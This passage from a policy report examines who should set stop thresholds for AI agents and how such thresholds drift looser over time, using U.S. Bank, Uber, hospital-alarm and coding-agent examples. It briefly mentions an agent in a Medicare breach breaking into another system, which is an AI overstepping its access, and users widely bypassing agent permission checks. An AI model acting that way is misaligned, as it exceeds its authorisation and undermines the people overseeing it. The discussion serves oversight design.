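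The argument is weaker against stops that don't depend on understanding the agent. A trading throttle works whatever fault causes the repeated trades, and Railway's 48-hour delay keeps a deleted database recoverable whatever led the agent to delete it. For the recruitment agent, the employer could hold all rejections for a week and halt the agent if it rejected twice the usual share of applicants. These measures would make the stop button useful, but they don't replace understanding, because they would miss a steady bias that left the total number of rejections unchanged.

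The draft oversight standard also seems more realistic than the article it supports. It has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", and two of its three kinds of oversight don't require anyone to watch continuously. Gardhouse and colleagues' point about deploying firms is also debatable. Article 26 tells these firms to take appropriate measures to follow the provider's instructions, which could include instructions about oversight. If a provider wrote "a recruiter must review every rejection above this score", an employer that ignored it would struggle to claim compliance. The firm's duty would then be only as precise as the provider's instructions, which would give the provider even more influence over the threshold.

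### NIST and Singapore

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's harmonised standards. NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance, but does not prescribe one. It also asks them to have ways to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use.

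The framework comes closest to a stop threshold in a passage quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It says organisations should safely stop developing and using a system that is already doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk until they can manage the danger. This applies to a whole system rather than to each action, as a stop threshold does. The profile, written mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, tells developers of large models to set their own risk-tolerance thresholds. It also advises each organisation to take on the risk-management tasks for which it has far better information or capability than others in the supply chain.

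In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for evidence on how to secure AI agents, including through human approval of consequential actions and ways to undo unwanted ones. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards, emphasizing security, identity and letting agents from different companies work together. Neither the request nor the initiative set a level at which an agent must stop.

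Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI is more direct about checkpoints. It comes from a government agency, not a standards body, but it works much like a method standard. An organisation first limits the agent's tools, data access and autonomy, then decides where a person must approve its actions. The framework's list of approval triggers, such as high-stakes and irreversible actions, gives the invoice firm a better starting point than NIST's general request to document its risk tolerance, but both leave the firm to choose the payment cap.

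### What a shared method would add

A standard test method can be valuable even without a numerical threshold because it makes different products comparable. Anthropic's published miss rates for auto mode range from 7% to 17%, but each comes from a different set of test cases. Customers can't tell from these figures how the product has changed or how it compares with a rival's. They could make both comparisons if a standard fixed the kinds of test case and the way to report results.

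A standard could also prevent weak claims. Suppose the maker of an invoice agent advertises that it caught nine out of ten test forgeries. With a test that small, the true catch rate could be as low as about 61%, using a one-sided 95% bound. An agent that caught all of 29 independent test forgeries would support a claim of at least 90%. Specialists can decide how much testing a claim needs better than a finance director or a member of parliament can, and the decision involves no judgement about how much fraud is acceptable.

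Small firms would benefit most. A bank can hire statisticians to design its own test, but the invoice firm can at best ask whether the product passed a recognised one. Regulators and insurers could refer to the same test instead of inventing their own, so a developer would have to run it only once.

The main danger of a method standard is that a firm mistakes a completed procedure for a safe result. A company could fill a risk management file with careful reasons for a reckless limit, or, like Knight Capital, have a limit that stops nothing. Such a standard therefore works better if it also requires firms to test the limit with an action that crosses it.

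### The cost of delay

Standards bodies work slowly because they seek consensus among many countries and interests. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes an October Commission proposal to cut the average development time from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, allow interim documents before a full standard is ready, and clarify when the Commission may issue "common specifications" as a fallback. Parliament and the Council have yet to approve it.

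Whether four years is too long depends on what the standard describes. ISO took 14 years to replace the 2011 edition of its industrial robot standard, but the pressure at which a hand starts to hurt didn't change in that time. Test forgeries, however, would be out of date within months. A number based on the error rates of today's agents would probably be obsolete before the committee published it, while a rule on how to measure those errors might last. This is a good reason for the AI committees to prefer methods to numbers, whatever other motives they have.

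Speeding up standards can leave known flaws in them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) explained that delayed AI standards could skip the formal vote if the earlier enquiry was positive. The committee would leave comments from the enquiry to the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned of lost consensus and serious unintended consequences. If a hospital pointed out during the enquiry that an oversight rule didn't work on a night ward, the rule could still take effect and stay in force until the next version.

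When a law depends on a standard that isn't ready, the law can be delayed too, as happened in the EU. CEN and CENELEC had no power to postpone the high-risk duties, but their lateness helped persuade legislators to do so. People who apply for a job through an AI system will get those protections 16 months later than planned.

### Who decides, and for whom

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members on JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, or 55% together (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Almost a quarter of that group came from US companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others are promoting permissive standards that could leave the AI Act with little effect.

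A count of members doesn't measure influence, and a consultant may represent almost anyone. Companies also employ many of the people who know how these systems fail. Consumer groups have had some say. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits the European consumer body ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. But participation requires time and money. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that a lack of resources or awareness often keeps academics and civil society from taking part.

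If industry does dominate, the likely result is a standard with no numerical threshold, rather than a lax one, because each company then stays free to choose its own. The drafts contain no such threshold, but this doesn't prove that industry got its way, since an independent committee might also have refused to set one risk level for both surgery and recruitment.

Outsiders have had difficulty judging the balance. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The campaigners relied on interviews, public documents and social media, so their count may contain errors. They then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called access to the committee's minutes and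 membership a significant issue because harmonised standards are part of EU law. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The drafts can also be expensive. DIN sells the one on human oversight from €105.20, although the Commission's October proposal would guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law.

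Public officials have limited control over what the committee writes. The Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private, "market driven and consensus-based" activity. Seven of its officials had registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advise on the law and comment on drafts but have no vote. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard that falls short of the legal requirements, and Parliament and member states can object after publication. None of them can simply replace a technical choice with one they prefer. For example, if the law required only "safe" contact and a committee set the limit at the 75th percentile of pain, officials who preferred the 25th might have no grounds to reject it.

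This lack of a public mandate matters a great deal when a committee decides how many qualified applicants an agent may wrongly reject, though it matters little when the committee decides how many test cases support a claim. The risk management draft has an annex on fundamental rights that covers how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them, but it lets the provider choose the level. Keeping numbers out of the standard therefore leaves the value judgement to a company that the rejected applicants never chose and that earns its money from the employer.

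## Dividing the decision among the four

A public authority could act for the rejected job applicants, but it seldom knows how a particular agent fails or what an unfilled vacancy costs the employer. The developer knows more about the failures, and the employer knows more about the cost of the vacancy. The main reason to divide the decision is that each setter lacks something another has.

### Six tests

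| Test | Developer | Deploying firm | Sector regulator | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of failure rates | Strong: it sees the same agent fail at many customers. | Weak: it may wait years to see a rare error once. | Medium: it can demand data but relies on companies to supply them. | Medium: its experts know the technology, but it runs no agents. |
| Knowledge of local stakes | Weak: it can't tell practice data from a hospital's prescriptions. | Strong: it knows its suppliers, patients and cash reserves. | Medium: it knows the industry but not each firm. | Weak: it writes for thousands of firms at once. |
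| Incentive | Mixed: it sells uninterrupted work but fears a public disaster. | Mixed: it pays for some errors but gains most from speed. | Mixed: it earns nothing from speed but takes the blame for accidents. | Mixed: companies employ many of the people who write the text. |
| Right to impose risk on third parties | Weak: outsiders never agreed to its terms. | Weak: its customers may consent, but other people have not. | Strong: a legislature gave it the authority and can take it away. | Weak: its members answer to no electorate. |
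| Speed of revision | Strong: it can update every customer overnight. | Strong: a manager can change a cap the same day. | Weak: a new rule often takes years. | Weak: its committees usually need years to reach consensus. |
| Power to enforce | Medium: it can build in blocks, but customers can switch products. | Medium: it controls its own agent and nobody else's. | Strong: it can fine a firm or withdraw its licence. | Weak: firms may ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires it. |

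The weight of each test depends on who gets hurt, so these ratings should not be added up. If a forged invoice costs only the firm that paid it, nobody needs a right to impose the risk, and the firm's local knowledge should be decisive. If the agent can injure a patient, the right to impose that risk takes priority, however well the hospital knows its wards.

*Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a report from Denmark's environment agency, states the principle behind this test, which is that other people's activities, such as industry, should not significantly increase the risks of our daily life without our consent. An individual can't negotiate with every hospital or factory nearby, so in practice a public authority has to consent on everyone's behalf.

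Norway's offshore oil rules instead require each operator to set its own criteria for the acceptable risk of major accidents and environmental damage, because the operator is responsible for finding and controlling the hazards. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, examined this practice using expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. They concluded that the authorities should write any such criteria, as in Britain, because criteria written by industry would not generally serve society. Criteria set by the invoice firm would have the same problem, because the firm counts only a quarter of each loss. The debate in Norway continues. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, a summary from the country's offshore regulator, Havtil, describes four ways of regulating the criteria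 and finds advantages and drawbacks in all of them.

### Who others think should decide

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which concerns decisions to develop and release the most capable models, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set thresholds. They argue that regulators have better incentives than companies when the harm falls on society, and that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But they consider estimates of these risks highly unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.

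Koessler and colleagues doubt that risks can be estimated reliably, so they would let a risk threshold inform a decision without determining it. Crossing the threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. For a deployed agent, the nearest equivalent is to escalate an action instead of blocking it. Their doubts matter less for forged invoices, which a firm can count every month, than for a disaster that has never happened.

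Legitimacy doesn't make a number accurate, either. In a comparison that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Differences in the benefits of these activities can hardly justify a 100,000-fold difference in acceptable risk.

Even so, government sets the threshold in most dangerous industries. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four, public agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet it, whereas AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. US nuclear operators must show that the risk of core damage to a reactor is below one in 10,000 a year. Britain's nuclear regulator relies more on judging whether each operator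 has reduced the risk until further reductions would cost far too much for what they achieve. The British approach may suit AI agents that change live software, because nobody has found a good quantity to measure there.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that government cap a property of the agent itself, its "agency". The paper divides agency into how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Each trait would be measured by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A control program would then shift that activity up or down until the trait reached a chosen level. Regulators could require tests before deployment, set lower limits for sensitive industries, and prohibit any agent above an absolute ceiling. Insurers could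 charge more for agents with more agency.

A limit on persistence might have helped in the Medicare breach, where an agent failed to get data from one institute and then broke into another system. But the invoice agent can pay a forged invoice without being rigid or persistent, so a ceiling on agency can't replace a threshold on actions. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which most deploying firms don't have. Boddy and Joseph present it as a proposal that still needs testing. Earlier research used similar probes to control a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age or education, not an agent's behavior over a long task.

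Another approach leaves the level to firms and makes them pay for bad outcomes. It rests on the economic analysis of accident law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to agents. On this analysis, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and if several parties can reduce it, any party that bears no liability will invest too little in prevention. The book finds that current law assigns liability badly. For example, it holds the supervisor who approved the last step liable, but not the designer of the memory system that caused the error. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly assigns responsibility to the party best able to prevent, monitor or control a risk, but argues that liability should complement certification rather than replace it. The chapter on liability supports this view, because it showed that many victims never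 discover the cause of their loss or can't prove it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus divides the work by task. Besides the split between developers and deploying firms described in the first chapter, it recommends that whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs reverse the agent's effects when necessary. In the PocketOS case, that was the hosting company, Railway. This division gives each task to someone able to do it, but it doesn't limit the risk a deploying firm may choose for other people.

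### What 166 experts preferred

The best evidence of expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part. The survey had 98 statements under 13 questions, which covered what thresholds should measure, how to justify them, who should set and verify them, and what should happen when a system exceeds one. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 of them rated the statements on who should set thresholds.

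| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies, for example with governments setting the outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving the decision to AI companies. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds (+1.56). Support for panels is harder to interpret, because a panel that includes everyone is easy to agree with and participants could do so without accepting drawbacks such as slow decisions. A panel also couldn't meet every time a firm wanted to change its invoice cap.

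The survey statement that governments should set outer bounds and companies should set individual thresholds is the closest to the division proposed below, and its mean rating was neutral. A mean near zero can reflect indifference or disagreement, and the statement left out deploying firms and standards bodies. Still, the survey provides no support for dividing the decision this way, so the case for it has to rest on the six tests.

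Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, not authoritative. Only 116 people finished the survey, and about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have implied that they were. It also covered advanced AI systems in general, and many of its statements were about a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. So an expert who wants a panel to decide whether a company may release a model might still let a finance director set an agent's payment cap.

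### A division in layers

Each setter could decide the part it handled best in the tests. The regulator would set a minimum level of caution for actions that can harm third parties. A standards body would specify how to measure risk and test the check. The developer would choose the default settings and block a few actions absolutely. The deploying firm could then choose a stricter level for its own case.

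When thresholds differ, the strictest applies. Suppose the regulator's floor requires an agent to stop at a risk of 0.056%. A firm that would prefer 0.22%, because it bears only a quarter of the loss, must still use 0.056%. A firm with little cash in reserve may set a stricter threshold of 0.02%, which then applies. Firms can therefore use their local knowledge to protect themselves but not to shift risk onto others.

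Rules in finance and medicine already work partly like this. Under RTS 6, the EU's regulation on algorithmic trading, a client's order has to stay within the trading firm's limits as well as the client's own. The FDA clears a glucose range for an insulin system, and the patient can choose a target within it. Neither example has all four layers, and nobody appears to have tested the full arrangement on AI agents.

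### Where the layers can fail

The division leaves a gap if each setter counts only its own share of the harm. Suppose outsiders bear $7,500 of a $10,000 loss and the firm bears $2,500, while a review costs the usual $5 and has a catch rate of 0.9. A regulator that counts only the outsiders' loss would set the floor at about 0.074%, and the firm would prefer 0.22%. A payment with a 0.06% risk would go through without review under either threshold, although a $5 review would prevent $5.40 of total loss on average. With an even split, both would choose 0.11%, twice the right level. The regulator should therefore count the whole loss, including the firm's share, whenever a substantial part falls on outsiders.

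A floor can also allow too much risk if the regulator divides it by type of accident. US rocket launches once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each 30 in a million. Koessler and colleagues report that the industry later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but if the regulator had added a fourth category with the same limit, the permitted total would have risen by a third. A floor for agents should likewise cover the total harm, so that a developer can't raise the permitted total by splitting one risk into several.

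Letting the strictest threshold prevail also makes agents more likely to stop too early. Suppose three setters choose independently, and each is equally likely to choose half the right level, the right level or double. Using the strictest of their thresholds, instead of relying on one setter, cuts the chance of a threshold that is too high from one in three to one in 27, because all three would have to make the same mistake. But it raises the chance of a threshold half as high as it should be from one in three to 19 in 27. The extra stops are worth accepting when the agent might cause an overdose, but not when it might misspell a word in an email. The regulator and the developer should therefore leave most actions to the deploying firm and set thresholds only where they have a particular reason.

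Some rules can't be ranked by strictness. A payment cap and a hold on changed bank details measure different things, so both should apply. If they require different responses, a hard block should override an escalation, and an escalation should override a soft warning. Choosing the stricter response doesn't work when stopping is itself dangerous. If the developer's rule stops a drug when a reading is missing and the hospital's rule forbids interrupting treatment, neither is more cautious. The regulator should then approve one fallback mode that accounts for both harms, and no other layer should be able to replace it with a plain halt.

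The most serious weakness of dividing the decision may be that it blurs who is responsible for harm. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a study, *Agents of Chaos*, which found that under current frameworks neither an agent's owner nor its provider is clearly responsible for what the agent does to others. Having more parties set the thresholds could make this worse, since the firm can blame the minimum threshold, the regulator can blame the standard, and the standards body can blame the developer.

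Blame also depends on whether the agent escalated. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians authorised to prescribe. The clinicians held organisations more responsible than individuals for harm from an AI prescriber, but accepted more responsibility themselves when the agent had brought the case to a clinician for review. That seems fair only if the clinician had the time and information to decide.

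The remedy is to give every threshold one named owner and to log which threshold applied to each action. If an agent passes a payment that its firm's cap should have stopped, the log can be used to trace the failure to the firm. If the payment was below every threshold, the owner of the relevant threshold has to explain why it was set at that level. Compliance with the floor should not be a complete defence, because firms that know of a special danger would then have little reason to set stricter thresholds.

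### Three agents

The table applies the division to three agents. The figures for the invoice agent's cap and the forgery test come from earlier chapters, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Agent and number | Who sets it | Who may loosen it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent: $200 of computing a day | Engineering manager | The same manager | The team |
| Code agent: no connections outside the sandbox | Developer, as a default block | The firm's head of security | Owners of any system it could then reach |
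| Invoice agent: $5,400 cap for unchanged bank accounts | Finance director | Finance director and outside accountant together | The firm's bank and insurer |
| Invoice agent: hold every payment to a changed account | Developer, as a default | A clerk, for one payment, after phoning the supplier | The supplier |
| Invoice agent: catch 90% of test forgeries | Regulator, using a standards body's test | Only the regulator | Firms and developers |
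| Medication agent: largest dose change without a clinician | Regulator, from the maker's trial data | Only the regulator | Clinicians and patients |
| Medication agent: confidence needed to act alone | Developer proposes, regulator approves, hospital may raise | Hospital, back to the approved level | Prescribing clinicians |

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a computing environment, with no live data and no connection to other systems. If a mistake by the code agent costs $20 to undo, a $5 review that catches 90% of mistakes is worth its cost only when the chance of a mistake exceeds about 28%. The agent should therefore run almost freely, and a regulator has nothing to add. The most important setting is the limit of zero outside connections. Once someone raises it, the agent is no longer in a sandbox and needs thresholds for whatever it can reach, so a programmer in a hurry shouldn't make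 that decision alone. The standards body would contribute a test of whether the sandbox is closed, and a sandbox that contains copied customer records would fail it even with no connections.

For the invoice agent, the firm does most of the work of setting thresholds because most of the loss is usually its own. The finance director can lower the cap alone but needs the accountant's agreement to raise it. The firm should tell the bank about any increase because the bank may have its own cap, and the insurer because the increase changes the risk it covers. The developer's default stops the agent when an invoice gives a new bank account, which is what a forger most often needs. The developer can set this default without knowing anything about the firm. A supplier can also expose the forgery if it hears that someone has asked to change its bank details.

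The medication agent needs all four layers. Utah is piloting an agent that processes renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state or the FDA authorised it. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. So even which regulator sets the floor is unsettled, and a state could permit an agent the FDA has not examined. If both claim authority, the stricter dose limit should apply until they agree.

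Few clinicians in the survey would let an agent prescribe without sign-off. About 24% supported it for renewing low-risk drugs for patients with no complex conditions, and 14% for those with complex conditions. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for renewing high-risk drugs. The clinicians came from email lists and may not represent the profession, and they have a professional interest in keeping the decision. But the pattern is reasonable and suggests that the regulator should set different floors for renewals, dose changes and new drugs.

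LaRocco and colleagues also want a confidence threshold that sends uncertain cases to a clinician. If a case has several defensible treatments, the agent should show the clinician the options. If the case is unlike anything in its training data, the agent should make no recommendation, because a busy clinician might accept a guess. They suggest holding the clinician responsible for choosing among reasonable options, and the developer responsible for the model's failure to detect an unfamiliar case. The hospital therefore has a clear reason to log why the agent escalated. This approach depends on the agent's confidence being accurate, which the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt, so the fixed limit on dose changes should apply however confident the agent is.

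### When no sector regulator exists

No sector regulator supervises how an ordinary firm pays invoices, so no one is yet responsible for the forgery test in the table. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, since most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The firm therefore has to set its own floor, and the simplest way is to calculate the threshold as if the firm would pay for the whole loss, including the part that falls on others.

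Some firms will not do this voluntarily, but general law still applies to them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* notes that Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary, but organisations there are still legally accountable for what their agents do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have made unauthorised and irreversible actions by agents foreseeable. If so, a director could not excuse the harm by calling the agent unpredictable, and could not responsibly deploy it without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. Developers may also face liability. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells AI screening software, had acted as the employer's agent, but it did not decide whether Workday was liable.

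Business partners can impose a floor by contract. A bank can cap the agent's transfers, and a large customer can refuse to deal with a firm whose agent has no tested stop. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond to pay for harm before certification. A customer could demand the same without waiting for a certifier. Insurers could in principle vary premiums with the threshold, but they need a way to estimate expected loss from an agent's recorded behaviour. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works on that measurement, which it says earlier proposals for insuring agents took for granted. These private floors protect people who have some bargaining power but do little for a job applicant or a small supplier.

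Somebody also has to collect reports of near misses, the harmful actions that a person caught in time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that no binding AI framework requires companies to report them. Without a regulator, a trade association could gather anonymous reports from its members. The mid-sized firm sees five forgeries a month, but 200 such firms together would see 1,000, enough to notice a new kind of fraud within weeks.

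### A say for the people at risk

The people exposed to a threshold usually know the least about it. In the expert survey, participants agreed that those most affected should contribute (+1.04) and were less keen on input from the general public (+0.66). Some warned that neither group may have enough technical knowledge. The setter therefore has good reason not to ask a supplier whether 0.056% is the right number, but can ask whether it would rather wait two more days for its money or run a small risk that the money goes to a forger. A supplier can easily answer that question, and the setter can turn such answers into values for c and L.

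US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before deciding. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this participation makes decisions more legitimate and also improves them, because affected people often have local knowledge that the agency lacks. Nurses, for example, would know that a proposed limit would set off alarms all night. Agencies must also give their true reasons, which lets a court check the process even when it can't judge the technical answer. Caputo would let an AI system research and propose a threshold, but suggests that an accountable human may still need to accept or reject it.

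Written comments favour organisations with the time to write them. A hospital could instead put patients on the committee that approves the medication agent's limits, and an employer could consult recent applicants, including some its agent rejected. Whoever sets the limits can also give some groups more protection, whether or not they take part. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. A medication agent could have a lower dose limit for children and for patients who can't report a side effect.

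Consultation works best when people can also refuse to let the agent act alone. A patient can ask for a clinician to approve every dose change, and a supplier can insist on a phone call before any change to its bank details. Each request makes the threshold stricter only for whoever makes it, so it fits the rule that the strictest threshold prevails. A job applicant can refuse less easily if every large employer uses the same agent, so a regulator would have to guarantee a human review.

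## Checking whether a threshold has been loosened for throughput

A patient who insists on a clinician's approval makes a medication agent's threshold stricter. Pressure inside the organisation that runs the agent is usually towards a looser one, because every stop reduces throughput, the amount of work the agent finishes in a given time. Even if the decision about the initial threshold is divided well, somebody still has to check a year later whether the threshold has changed.

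### Why small adjustments tend to loosen

The invoice firm notices a needless stop the same day, but it may not discover a missed one until the real supplier asks for its money, perhaps two months later. A finance director who reviews the $10,000 cap at the end of the month therefore sees all the harm from needless stops but almost none of the harm from missed ones.

The problem is worse when losses are rare. Suppose a looser threshold saves a firm $200 a month in reviews but adds a 1% monthly chance of a $50,000 loss. The change costs the firm $300 a month on average, yet 89% of the firms that make it will get through the first year without a loss. Those firms will have saved $2,400 and will seem to have good evidence for loosening the threshold again. Each adjustment starts from the last one, so a threshold can drift a long way without anyone making a reckless decision.

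### U.S. Bank cut its alerts to fit its staff

U.S. Bank used software to alert investigators to transactions that might involve money laundering. The alerts didn't halt payments, but the bank had to choose a level for them, much as the invoice firm chooses a cap. In February 2018, the bank's parent company settled criminal charges over that choice and accepted as accurate the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

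Part of the software scored transactions every month by how unusual they were. On the vendor's advice, the bank had it produce a fixed number of alerts rather than investigating everything above a chosen score. The bank cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. A quota like this loosens the threshold whenever the number of transactions grows. 500 alerts cover the most unusual 0.05% of a million transactions, but only 0.025% of two million.

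The bank usually justified the cuts by saying that investigators should concentrate on a second set of alerts, which came from 22 rules and were more likely to point to crime. But the bank also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. In June 2013, the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank knew what it was missing because it had investigated samples of alerts just below its limits since at least 2007. By October 2009, 17 of the 47 alerts tested that year (36%, misreported as 26% in an internal memo) had led to a report to the authorities. In November 2011, an employee told the compliance officer that the rate over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. Staff wanted to lower the limits but had too few investigators, so the bank stopped the tests in April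 2012. The official minutes gave a false reason, that most of these customers would eventually cross the limit. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the limit.

A new compliance officer then ordered an end to the quota. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with fixed scores chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month.

*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, describes the consequences. When the bank re-examined several six-month periods, it filed 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of suspicious activity. The alert limits accounted for 1,528 of those reports. The parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million, and the bank paid the Treasury another $70 million.

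High review costs can't justify the limits. In 2014, a consultant sampled 68 accounts that fell below them and found 26 (38%) with unusual activity that it couldn't explain. At that rate, by the break-even formula, a $100 review that catches 90% of such cases pays for itself if catching one is worth more than about $290. The late reports covered an average of about $330,000 each. But the bank paid for the investigators, and most of the benefit of catching money launderers went to other people.

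Prosecutors rarely obtain records this detailed, so we can't tell how common the practice is. FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for it.

### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her movements.

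The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, only harder braking than Uber allowed could have prevented the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

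Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It had accepted that the car would miss more necessary stops so that it would make fewer unnecessary ones.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had also fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), said emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the final report, Volvo's system was switched off for technical reasons, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. The wish to avoid needless braking therefore explains the delay better than it explains why Volvo's system was off. In Volvo's simulations, which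 assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could test more cars. This also weakened the last safeguard, because Uber relied on the remaining operator to brake in an emergency. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

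Removing the delay alone might not have saved Herzberg, because the system recognised the danger so late, but braking during that second could have reduced the force of the impact. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber was able to test with both safeguards once it had a strong enough reason to work on them.

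### Alarms that hospital staff turn off

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reports that between 85% and 99% of alarms need no clinical response and that one patient can set off several hundred a day. Staff stop noticing the alarms, and some turn the volume down, switch alarms off or set limits outside the safe range.

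The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. In 36 of the 98, someone had wrongly switched off an alarm. Reporting is voluntary and covers only a small share of events, so we can't tell from these figures how often such deaths happen. Still, the cases show that thresholds can drift without a profit motive, because a nurse who silences an alarm gains only quiet and time for other patients.

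Staff also tend to loosen alarm limits when they adjust them. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff changed the heart-rate limits for only about half of patients. The median change raised the upper limit by 5 beats a minute and lowered the lower limit by 1, and the changes usually came too late to help.

Another intensive care unit, described in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, loosened its default settings in stages. It silenced the alarm for one type of extra heartbeat in 2014. In 2016 it lowered the oxygen level that triggers an alarm from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before that alarm from 10 seconds to 15. The unit was trying to reduce alarm fatigue, and each change may have been right, but a list of changes isn't enough to tell whether the unit went too far.

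### How users of coding agents loosen their own checks

Programmers do something similar with coding agents. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had hand-written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

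The 97% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. But testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the planted dangerous commands, which suggests that many approvals are automatic. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some requests carefully, but they may be judging whether a plan is good rather than whether it is safe.

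The hand-made rules are stronger evidence of drift because they last. A programmer who adds one to save time on a busy day has little reason to remove it later. Anthropic published these figures to argue for its automated check, but they come from ordinary use, not a test. While the automated check is on, it ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

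### When fewer stops are safer

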